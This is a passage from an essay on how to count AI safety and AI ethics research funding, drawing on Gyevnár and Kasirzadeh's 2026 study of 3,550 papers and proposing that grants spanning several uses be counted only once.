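Readers can use these figures without first agreeing on a definition of safety. Someone who thinks safety includes every harm can use the $12. For a reader concerned with understanding models, the amount is between $0.80 and $1.30, depending on how the unsorted projects are classified, and its ratio to funding for capabilities and applications is between 1 to 110 and 1 to 68. A further line could show how much of the $0.80 concerns the most advanced models.

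People may still disagree about how to divide the next $100, and no method of counting will resolve that. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace some of the tension between AI ethics and AI safety to competition for scarce resources such as funding and public attention. Separate figures could intensify this competition by giving each side a number to defend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also criticize arrangements in which one group handles fairness, another handles alignment, and problems that involve both are overlooked.

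Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and sorted each one twice, once using only its own field's list of topics and once using both lists. The lack of interpretability and explainability was a prominent concern in both fields. Ethics papers more often dealt with explanations that were missing, inappropriate or impossible to act on, while safety papers more often dealt with mechanistic interpretability as a way to monitor and control models. But some recent ethics papers also studied mechanistic interpretability, so sorting by conference would have put them in the wrong group.

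A spending count could list a project under more than one use, provided that the total includes its money only once. A grant for a method that detects a model's reliance on a clerk's name, and then produces accurate notices for the affected applicants, would appear under both oversight and explanations for affected people. The report would state the size of the overlap so that readers adding the two figures could avoid counting the grant twice.
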